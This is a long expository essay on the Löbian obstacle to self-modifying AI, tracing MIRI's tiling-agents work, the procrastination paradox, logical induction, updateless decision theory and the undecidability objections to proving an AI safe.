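Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried to specify a simple AI that approves a rewrite of itself only after proving the rewrite safe, and found that it could not approve even an exact copy of itself. Their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, is about "tiling" agents, which approve very similar successors with the same goals, like a tile repeated across a floor. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the draft, Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and a second workshop followed in April 2013.

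### An agent that considers a successor

Suppose a program controls the heating of a greenhouse, and its goal G is to keep out frost until spring. It takes an action only after proving in a formal theory T that the action achieves G. It can lock the thermostat at one setting until spring or hand control of it to a new program.

The new program follows the same rule and uses the same theory, but it is better at finding proofs, so it may find a setting that keeps out frost and saves fuel. If it finds no proof, it will lock the thermostat at a default of 15 degrees, which the first program has already proved safe.

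The first program can't predict which setting the new one will choose without doing the new program's work itself, which would make the new program unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, generalises this point. An agent has to approve a more intelligent successor based on how it makes decisions, without predicting each decision.

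The first program would like to prove the following in T:

1. The new program chooses a setting other than the default only if T proves that this setting keeps out frost.
2. So, whichever setting it chooses, T proves that the setting keeps out frost. (T already proves this for the default.)
3. If T proves that a setting keeps out frost, then the setting does keep out frost.
4. So the new program will keep out frost.

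The first program can establish lines 1 and 2 by reading the new program's code. Line 3 is a claim about the truth of T's own theorems. Anyone who believes T's axioms will accept it, but T can't prove such claims in general.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

The logician M. H. Löb published the theorem in 1955, in answer to a question from his colleague Leon Henkin. It applies to any theory T that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Let □P stand for the statement "T proves P". Löb's theorem is then:

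If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The arrow means "if … then". T can therefore prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. The derivation uses three facts about □:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and arithmetic is enough to check one.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together give □B, because joining the two proofs makes a proof of B.
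- T proves □A → □□A. This is the first fact again, now as a theorem of T.

The proof of Löb's theorem also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers gives a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. S means "if T proves this sentence, then P".

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T:

1. S → (□S → P), from the construction of S.
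2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 and the second fact.
4. □S → □□S, from the third fact.
5. □S → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P → P.
7. S, because line 6 is equivalent to S.
8. □S, from line 7 and the first fact.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

This derivation works for any statement P, so a theory that could prove □P → P for every P would prove every statement, including false ones.

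### Why the greenhouse program is stuck

Line 3 of the greenhouse argument contains a separate claim for each thermostat setting. For 10 degrees, the claim is □P → P, where P is "10 degrees keeps out frost". By Löb's theorem, T proves this claim only if it already proves P.

For a setting of −5 degrees, P is false, and T can presumably prove this. If T also proved □P → P for this setting, it would prove that −5 degrees keeps out frost, and so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the new program would never choose −5 degrees. But the first program can't use that fact, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent theory of this kind from proving its own consistency.

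The first program can therefore trust the new one only about settings that the first program can prove safe by itself, which defeats the purpose of building a better successor. An exact copy is no easier to approve, unless the first program can predict what the copy will do.

None of this makes the successor dangerous. The designers can still prove that every later version keeps its goal if they assume that T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. They can hold that belief outside T or prove it in a stronger theory. The AI has to prove the same result about later versions inside T, where it cannot assume that T is sound.

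The difficulty also affects agents that weigh the probabilities of outcomes but check their plans by proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default plan, a "suggester" that proposes alternatives, and a verifier. The agent adopts a suggestion only if the suggester supplies a valid proof that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

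The default action can be to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world. Fallenstein and Soares took their goal from Goertzel, who wanted an AGI that was "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, and the verifier is meant to keep it from being destructive.

Before it installs a successor of the same kind, the agent has to prove that its description of what happens after the installation is correct, that the successor's default is at least as good as its own, and that whatever the successor does is at least as good as the successor's default. The first two are assumptions about the environment and the two defaults. The third requires trusting the successor's proofs. If T could justify that trust for every possible action, it would also prove that no action is worse than the successor's default, which would make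 the default the worst possible plan.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem when it considers a successor that uses the same theory. It also has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case a later version might "prove" anything and happen to adopt the best plan. The lever-pressing rewrite avoided both problems because the new program relied on no further proofs and the reward per step had a known limit.

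### A successor with a weaker theory

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving that T's own theorems are true, but a stronger theory can prove this about a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ has all the axioms of T₀ and, for every statement, the further axiom that if T₀ proves it, it is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁. The greenhouse could then have three generations of programs:

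1. The first program uses T₂ and considers a second that uses T₁. The second will choose a setting only if T₁ proves that it keeps out frost. T₂ has the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, so the first program can prove that the second will keep out frost, and it hands over the thermostat.
2. The second program uses T₁ and considers a third that uses T₀. The same argument works one level down, because T₁ has the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true.
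3. The third program uses T₀. It can still lock the thermostat at any setting that T₀ proves safe. But it can't approve a fourth program that also uses T₀, because it would need T₀ to prove that its own theorems are true.

The third program could approve one that used only the usual axioms of arithmetic, since ZFC proves those axioms true. This adds one more level, but the levels will still run out. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times.

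The designers could go beyond seven levels by starting with the billionth theory in the series, which would be easy to define. All these theories are consistent if a standard assumption about very large sets holds. A billion levels would be enough for the billion rewrites in Yudkowsky's illustration.

But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is also choosing a successor, namely itself at the next step. If it justified its continued operation this way, it would use up one level at every decision. At a thousand decisions per second, a billion levels would last less than 12 days. The agent could instead start with a theory that contains the whole series, but its first successor would have to use one of the numbered theories, and only finitely many levels would then remain.

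Each successor also has a weaker theory than its predecessor. For example, T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ can't prove its own consistency. This is awkward for a self-improving AI, because a later program might search for proofs far more efficiently and still have to reject a safe plan that its less intelligent predecessor could have proved safe.

### The procrastination paradox

To supply the missing trust, the designers could construct a theory whose axioms state that its own theorems are true, using the same method that produces self-referring sentences. But by Löb's theorem, this theory would prove every statement, so the greenhouse program could lock the thermostat at −5 degrees with a valid proof that this keeps out frost.

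Fallenstein and Soares use a simpler example to show that the problem doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a certain button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It waits if it can prove that the button will still get pressed, and otherwise it presses. Its argument for waiting is:

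1. At the next step, I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I press it, the goal is achieved.
3. If I wait, it will be because I have proved that somebody will press the button later. What I prove is true, so the goal is again achieved.
4. Either way the button will get pressed, so I can wait now.

The agent therefore waits. At every later step it finds the same argument and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the "procrastination paradox".

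Every version of the agent relies on the next one, and none has an independent reason to think that any version will press the button. This can continue indefinitely because there is no deadline and therefore no last step. If the button had to be pressed by noon, the agent could not use this argument at the last step before noon, so it would press the button then.

An agent that uses ordinary ZFC does press the button, because it can't prove the third line and so never finds an argument for waiting. The Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision here, but it also prevents the agent from approving harmless rewrites. Any remedy therefore has to give the agent more trust in its successors than ZFC does, without bringing back the paradox. Two attempts at this, one of which replaced proofs with probabilities, failed because of versions of the paradox.

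### Remedies that do not run out

One of the more promising remedies came from Benja Fallenstein (*Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, MIRI, 2013). She constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory can prove that certain theorems of the next are true. Each theory is still weaker than the one before in at least one respect, since it can't prove its own consistency, but the sequence has no last theory, so an agent can move along it forever.

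The drawback is that the agent can trust only theorems stating that something holds at every time, in a form that a computer can check for each time separately. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*, for every *t*" has this form if the environment is computable, but "Somebody will press the button at some time" does not. If a statement of the first kind is false, it fails at some particular time, so a finite calculation can refute it, whereas no finite amount of waiting can refute the second kind.

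Without the restriction, each theory in the sequence could prove that *all* the theorems of the next one are true. Each version of the button agent could then use the argument for waiting again, with its successor's theory in the third line. Every version would wait, and each would have proved the false statement that somebody will press the button. Unlimited trust in an endless line of successors would therefore require theories that prove false things, at least for an agent able to follow such a sequence.

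Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected utility by discounting the future. Suppose the first step has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and the agent gets a utility of 1 at each step if somebody has pressed the button by then. Pressing at the first step is worth 1 in total, pressing at the second is worth 1/2, and never pressing is worth 0. The agent can no longer show that waiting is just as good, so it presses at once.

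Discounting also puts comparisons between plans into the form the method can handle. After ten steps the remaining weight is less than 1/1000, so an agent can calculate the utility of the early steps and bound the utility of everything after them. If one plan is worse than another, a long enough calculation will show it. But the agent now values earlier outcomes more than later ones, whether or not its designers wanted it to. With these weights, everything after the 30th step counts for about a billionth of the total. Slower discounting would give later steps more weight, but a sufficiently distant future would still count for almost nothing.

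Fallenstein also devised parametric polymorphism, a method that appears in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and lets every generation use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol K, for an unspecified whole number, and a limited axiom of trust. If K is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about K, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the statement is true of K − 1.

Suppose that the greenhouse program now makes a fresh decision every day and takes an action only if the theory proves that there will be no frost for K days. Today it considers an action that also leaves an identical program in charge from tomorrow. If K is 0, there is nothing to prove. If K is greater than 0, it reasons as follows:

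1. Today's action keeps out frost today. The program proves this directly.
2. Tomorrow's program will act only if the theory proves that there will be no frost for K days from tomorrow.
3. By the axiom of trust, there will be no frost for K − 1 days from tomorrow.
4. Together with today, that makes K days without frost, so today's action meets the standard.

Tomorrow's program can use the same argument about the day after. The designers can also show from outside that the axioms are true whatever number K stands for. The axioms are true when K is 0, because the axiom of trust then has no effect. If they are true for one number, they are also true for the next. The guarantee therefore covers any number of days, although no single program proves that it lasts forever.

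The method suits goals that can be stated as avoiding something for K steps, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to leave an open-ended task to its successor. In the button example, using the axiom to show that somebody presses the button would require a proof that K is greater than 0, which isn't possible in the theory. Like the infinite sequence, this method works better for preventing harm than for delegating a task with no deadline.

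In the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky wrote that the paper did not even partially solve the corresponding problems for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. He considered the probabilistic problem more important than the Löbian obstacle. He had spent several chapters on the obstacle partly so readers would understand exactly what it meant for an agent to fail to tile.

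### Could an AI simply prove each rewrite safe?

In the 2013 discussions, a graduate student who had worked on program verification thought MIRI had chosen an unnecessarily naive method of proof. The student argued that an AI could examine each proposed piece of code and prove directly that it was safe. Since the AI would be writing the code itself, it could choose code that was easy to reason about.

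For example, the greenhouse program might divide temperatures into three bands, frost, cold and warm, and propose a new controller that turns the heater on in the cold band and off in the warm band. Suppose it can prove from the physics of the greenhouse that the temperature can't skip a band between two readings and can't fall while the heater is on. Then the next reading after a cold one must be cold or warm, and the same is true after a warm one. So if the greenhouse starts in either of these bands, there will never be a reading in the frost band. The proof needs only these two cases and includes no statement about what T can prove.

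The critic was right that engineers verify complicated programs in this way. Fallenstein replied that MIRI also started by requiring a safety proof for each rewrite, and that the difficulty arises when the new code will approve further rewrites. The first AI can't examine the code of the millionth, which will depend on design principles the first AI doesn't yet understand. It has to reason that the millionth AI will be safe because the 999,999th builds only safe successors, and so on back to the second. That argument holds only if what the successors prove is true.

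Another participant asked whether a safety module would really stop an AI from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It need not, because the AI can prove that both routines always return the same list, as in the proof of the card-sorting routine, and conclude that the new one is as safe as the old. The obstacle reappears if the faster routine gives the AI time to find proofs it would otherwise have missed. The AI will then act on those proofs, and showing that the two routines are equivalent does not show that the proofs' conclusions are true.

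The designers could also build approval of certain successors into the AI. A reader of the paper suggested that it was enough for each AI to check that its successor would act only on proofs in T and would pass on the same restriction. The AI would not have to prove that its successor achieves the goal, because the designers would already have decided that any such successor was acceptable.

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa works in a similar way. For each new level, it proves only a statement of the form "if the new level proves P, then the primitive checker can prove P". Such a statement is about whether P is provable, not whether it is true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

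This is practical for an AI that only has to avoid certain harms and whose designers are confident that T is sound. But it would prevent the AI from adopting a better system of logic, as the same reader noticed. It also works badly for the button agent, which could hand over control to an approved successor at every step and never press the button. An AI that approves successors because of a fixed rule can't tell when the rule no longer serves its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an AI that would approve a successor because it understood why the successor would achieve the goal.

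The graduate student also pointed out that people predict their own and other people's behavior without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein agreed, since people don't ordinarily act on formal proofs in one fixed theory, but she doubted that ordinary human reasoning was reliable enough for a very large number of rewrites. The obstacle therefore matters mainly for an AI that needs extremely high confidence and gets it from something like formal proof. If the early rewrites turned out to be few, or to need much less confidence, the critic's methods might be enough.

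### Whether the problem was worth studying

Another critic accepted the mathematics but doubted that it had much to do with future AI. He argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. He thought there might be 10^10 equally likely models, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He preferred to wait until it was clearer what AGI would look like, and in the meantime to help capable and well-meaning people into positions of influence.

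Yudkowsky replied that ideas from one model often carry over to others, and that computer science research would otherwise have to start again with every new program. He would have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping a fixed set of basic prices, because it would have given a new angle on how goals survive self-modification. This is a good answer to the figure of 10^10, which depends on the models having nothing in common, but a weaker answer to the preference for waiting, because Yudkowsky could not say how much of this particular mathematics would carry over.

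He also conceded that the problem might disappear for anyone able to build a Friendly AI, since that person would by definition have dealt with it somehow, perhaps as a side effect of other work. He acknowledged that studying it directly might be a shallow approach, but defended the work as a place to start, where researchers could at least find out whether a proof went through.

In his post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that first-order logic was a poor fit for most of the world outside a computer chip. He compared the research to explaining how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such an explanation is a long way from Deep Blue, but he argued that someone who can't give it is confused about chess and has no hope of building a real chess computer.

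The comparison works for chess because the idealised player and the real one have the same rules and aim. Nobody knew whether a realistic AI would resemble a theorem prover as closely, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he couldn't be certain it would.

A year later, Fallenstein and Soares also conceded that it is unrealistic to assume an agent would reason about its environment by formal logic, but they gave two reasons to start with that assumption. Logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of later versions, and they expected similar problems in systems that don't use formal proofs. The button example supports the second reason, since it needs only an agent that trusts its successor's conclusions as much as its own.

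The Löbian obstacle seems to be narrower than the procrastination paradox. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. He did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves.

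## Probabilistic self-trust and later work on reflective consistency

An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but it still needs a reason to keep its own way of reasoning. Researchers at MIRI kept looking for such a reason after they stopped insisting on strict proof. They wanted an agent to be reflectively consistent, meaning that if it examined how it reasons and decides, it would choose to continue in the same way.

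### An agent that would rewrite itself at once

Newcomb's Problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, shows how an agent can lack this property. A very good predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box. It puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the clear one behind, and otherwise leaves the closed box empty. The agent then takes either both boxes or only the closed one.

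An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects from now on. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, and the agent takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while those who take only the closed box get $990,000.

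Suppose the agent learns about the game a day before the predictor examines its code. Rewriting itself to take only the closed box would cause the predictor to put the million there. By the agent's own rule, the rewrite is worth about $979,000, so the agent makes it at once. The new program would still take both boxes from a predictor that had examined the old code, because the rewrite can't affect that prediction. Demski and colleagues call a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one "in some sense inconsistent".

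After the rewrite, the agent still has the goal of getting as much money as possible. But a proof that an AI will keep its goal has to describe the rule the AI uses to choose its actions, including its rewrites, so the proof no longer applies once the AI replaces that rule. Yudkowsky therefore treated goal stability as part of a larger problem. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he described the aim as a decision pattern that reproduces itself, including its goal.

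### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that considers a successor also faces uncertainty that ordinary probability theory leaves out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who doesn't know whether this digit is a 7 can find out by calculation, without observing anything. But the laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must already be certain of it. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, had recognized this problem by 1950.

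An agent that has read its successor's code, but has not worked out what the code will do, is in a similar position.

In September 2005, the month he described provably correct rewrites, Yudkowsky told Wei Dai on SL4 that he was trying to fit uncertainty about mathematics into decision theory. Earlier attempts were called "impossible possible worlds" because they let an agent consider worlds in which a mathematical falsehood is true. Dai (2005), who worked in cryptography, replied in *mathematical reasoning* that this formalism did not explain why people come to believe some unproved conjectures and not others.

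Dai also found a weakness in the Gödel machine. Its first program unavoidably makes assumptions about unproved conjectures, and the machine can't drop an assumption until it proves that assumption false. Suppose the program protects its data with a cipher that is secure only if a certain conjecture is true. The machine will keep the cipher until it proves the conjecture false, however much evidence builds up against it. Human cryptographers can't work like this, since nobody has proved that any cipher is computationally hard to break. More computing power might not help. Dai cited the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who argued that many natural mathematical questions may have no answer that follows from the usual axioms.

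### The probabilistic reflection principle

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the first of three main results. The paper itself, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, is by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent formal language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences.

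Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent gives to a sentence φ. The agent's language includes a symbol for P, so the agent can also give probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. It cannot be certain of the exact value of every P(φ), though this would be ideal. Suppose it were, and let G be a sentence that means "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) is less than 0.5, the agent is certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 0.5 or more, the agent is certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0, which is also a contradiction.

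Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked for slightly less. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P("φ") < *b*) = 1

The agent is certain that the probability it assigns to a sentence lies within any open interval that contains it, but it need not know the exact value. P(G) can now be 0.5. Every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers above and below it, so the agent can be certain that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower interval around 0.5, while assigning a 50% probability to P(G) being below 0.5.

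They proved that, for any consistent theory, some assignment of probabilities obeys this principle and is certain of all the theory's axioms. An agent can therefore have almost perfect knowledge of its own beliefs without contradicting itself. But the proof gives no way to compute such an assignment. The principle also doesn't let an agent safely trust later versions of itself, because an agent that used it this way could still fall into the procrastination paradox.

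### A successor too clever to predict

In their 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares turned to how an agent should reason about later versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. They call this Vingean reflection, after the principle that an agent can't predict such a version's actions in detail.

They argue that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect this principle. In that model, the agent compares every possible course of action and picks the best. To evaluate building a successor, it has to work out what the successor would do in each situation and how well that would turn out.

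The Alignment Forum's entry *Vingean reflection* turns the principle into a rule of logic that an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers such as "for every". The greenhouse program may rely on the statement "for every setting *s*, if the new program chooses *s*, then *s* keeps out frost", but not on "the new program will choose 12 degrees". Deep Blue's programmers had a belief of the first kind, that whatever move it chose would be part of an attempt to win.

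This lets researchers reject theories of self-trust that look successful only because the agent can foresee everything its successor will do. However, the report offers no probabilistic agent that meets this requirement for a solution. Fallenstein and Soares mostly review agents that use formal proofs, which seemed to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

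### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, also at MIRI, found a way to compute probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Their reasoner revises its probabilities every day, while a slow deductive process outputs theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a statement has a probability of 40% one day, anyone can buy or sell its shares for 40 cents that day.

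A trader is a strategy for placing orders based on all the prices so far. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, counting every outcome that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

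Suppose the reasoner always charges 5 cents for a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7". About one such share in ten will pay $1, so a trader who keeps buying them within a budget will gain about 5 cents per share indefinitely. A logical inductor has to prevent this, so its price for such shares approaches 10 cents unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to traders later in the list. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total, so no single trader can exploit the market.

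Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. Otherwise, a share in "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders could buy whenever the price was lower and sell whenever it wasn't. Continuity guarantees an intermediate price at which they do neither. A logical inductor's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents as the days pass. Christiano and his co-authors' principle allowed the same probability for G, but a computer can now calculate the logical inductor's prices.

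The self-trust property says roughly that, if *p* is any probability:

E_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

Here E_now is the reasoner's present estimate of how likely φ is, and ≳ means "at least about". Suppose the greenhouse program now assigns a low probability to 10 degrees being enough to keep out frost. If it assumes that tomorrow, after more computation, it will assign this a probability above 95%, then its present estimate under that assumption is at least about 95%. This is a probabilistic version of the step from "my successor has proved this" to "this is true", which Löb's theorem blocked.

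The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold at *p* with a gradual one, because a reasoner is sometimes right to distrust its future self. One example is the sentence "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If tomorrow's probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, and today's reasoner can see that. A logical inductor expects its future self to be wrong in such a case but still trusts it on ordinary questions.

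Logical inductors also acquire a limited trust in the axioms they use. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, a logical inductor that uses Peano arithmetic becomes almost certain by day *n* that no proof shorter than *f*(*n*) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms (assuming arithmetic is consistent). It never becomes almost certain that no proof of any length does.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and makes no decisions. They also proved that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day after which a logical inductor's confidence in it will stay above 99%, or any other chosen level. Such a function would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible in general.

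The criterion's main weakness for certification is that it concerns only the long run. Changing a market's prices on a finite number of days does not affect whether it satisfies the criterion. A reasoner that judged one rewrite a day could therefore be badly wrong about each of the first billion rewrites and still be a logical inductor.

### Self-trust in a proof assistant

Fallenstein also worked on strict proof with the computer scientist Ramana Kumar. Their 2015 paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, describes an implementation in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step.

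They wanted HOL4 to be able to infer φ from "φ is provable". Because of Löb's theorem, its ordinary logic can't justify this step in general, so they added the assumption that a certain very large infinite set exists. HOL4 can then construct a model in which everything its ordinary logic proves is true. Their software proves that φ has the same meaning inside and outside the model, and φ follows. By assuming an endless series of such sets, they extended this to a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

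Fallenstein and Kumar turned part of the theory into working software, but the trust still comes from stronger axioms, as in the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂. They built tools for reasoning about an agent that replaces itself, but did not build such an agent.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, that can change its own rules while running. A small checker, the "gate", accepts a change only if it comes with a machine-checked proof that the new rules extend the old ones without altering existing results. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejected another change that would have doubled every numerical result.

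A language model can propose both the change and its proof, since only the checker has to be reliable. The interpreter can change the gate's requirements, but only through another gate one level up. Amin's design is close to the provably correct rewrites that Yudkowsky described in 2005, but it preserves the results of programs rather than a goal about the world. Amin leaves open how far such a tower of gates can be justified in theory.

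### Tiling research after MIRI changed direction

MIRI moved away from this work. In December 2020 it reported that a newer line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By late 2024 Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, knew of nobody else from the earlier group who was still working on tiling.

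Demski and colleagues proved their tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the response to its situation that it would have chosen to commit to in advance. In Newcomb's Problem, it would have chosen to commit to taking only the closed box, so it takes only that box and gains nothing by rewriting itself.

The first version of the theory chooses each response separately, which can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then presses again, knowing each time whether this is the first or second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to pressing green on the other try, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*), so red looks better whenever *q* is below one third. It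 may then press red both times and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself. The second version avoids this by choosing all its responses together, but it then has no later decisions that it must trust without predicting them.

The main theorem is about the first version. It states that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, under five assumptions:

- Results depend on what the agent does, and not on how its code produces that behavior.
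- Each modification changes only one response, and can't force a further modification.
- The best response in one situation is still the best if the agent also responds well in the other, which rules out traps like the one with the buttons.
- The agent knows that it will decide by the updateless rule.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as if it had already found the best option.

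The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle in the sense that this agent doesn't have to know what it will do later. But Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken that assumption by allowing an error whose average approaches zero as the agent learns. This would be more realistic, but large errors could continue forever as long as they became rare enough. For example, an agent that made a serious error at rewrites 1, 10, 100 and every later power of ten would have made ten by its billionth rewrite. Any of those ten could have been fatal, even though the average error would be almost zero.

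Logical induction cannot simply replace these unrealistic assumptions, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. Demski and colleagues sketch some extra conditions that might solve this problem, but have not proved that they would.

### How much of the certification aim survives

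Even if all its assumptions were true, the tiling theorem would give much less than Yudkowsky asked for in 2005. He wanted proof to rule out changes made by mistake, but the theorem addresses whether an agent would want to change itself. Its model assumes that every modification works as intended, so such mistakes can't happen. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is, so it might still change.

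The later probabilistic work offers no equivalent of the tiny failure rate per rewrite that made proof attractive. The two software projects keep the strict standard, but they apply it to mathematical statements and the results of programs.

Researchers still want an explicit argument that leads from stated assumptions to the conclusion that an agent deserves trust. In his profile for the MATS research program, Abram Demski writes that nobody can prove absolute safety from no assumptions, but that researchers need to keep track of their assumptions and connect them rigorously. The proof Yudkowsky wanted in 2005 also rested on an assumption, the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but hardly anyone doubts that one. In contrast, no realistic agent can be relied on to know how good its choices will be before making them.

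Demski also still doubts that observation is enough. In another version of *Abram Demski*, he argues that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. He now gives perfecting decision theory a lower priority and is trying to model something closer to what happens at AI companies. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents the progress of AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. An answer would have to hold after a limited amount of thinking to help anyone decide whether to run a particular AI, and logical induction does not yet provide such guarantees.

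## The objection that Friendliness is undecidable or unprovable

Some critics argue that searching for a better method of proof is pointless because mathematical logic already rules out a proof of Friendliness. They rely mainly on Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem or on results related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The dispute is about whether these theorems, which nobody contests, apply to an AI designed so that its makers can prove things about it.

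### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is about a program's behavior, meaning the output it gives for each input. A property of behavior is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The Alignment Forum's entry *Rice's Theorem* explains that, for any such property, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program has it. So no procedure can tell, for every piece of code, whether it is free of bugs.

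The theorem builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that applies it to its own code, then runs forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The procedure would be wrong about that program.

Now suppose that somebody has a procedure for deciding whether any given program is safe, in the sense that it never takes a certain harmful action. To find out whether a program M stops, they write a new program with two steps:

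1. Simulate M, without letting it affect anything outside the simulation.
2. Take the harmful action.

The new program reaches its unsafe second step only if M stops, so it is safe exactly when M runs forever. The safety procedure could therefore determine whether any given M stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The opening post of *design implement and verify*, a discussion on LessWrong, applies this to Friendliness, treated as a yes-or-no property of programs. A critic replied that the argument proves too much, since it also works for the property "adds two numbers". The critic's example is a program that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and first runs some other program T for *a* steps. If T has stopped by then, the first program returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. It adds correctly for every input only if T never stops, so no procedure can decide for every T whether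 the program adds correctly. But nobody writes calculators like this, and people have no trouble making calculators that work.

Yudkowsky had already given this answer in his 2006 draft, using multiplication as an example. Engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand, even though no procedure can recognize every system that multiplies. Similarly, he argued, civil engineers can say that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles without being able to judge every possible structure. They need only one design whose strength they can calculate, and they can leave a safety margin instead of working out the exact load at which it would collapse.

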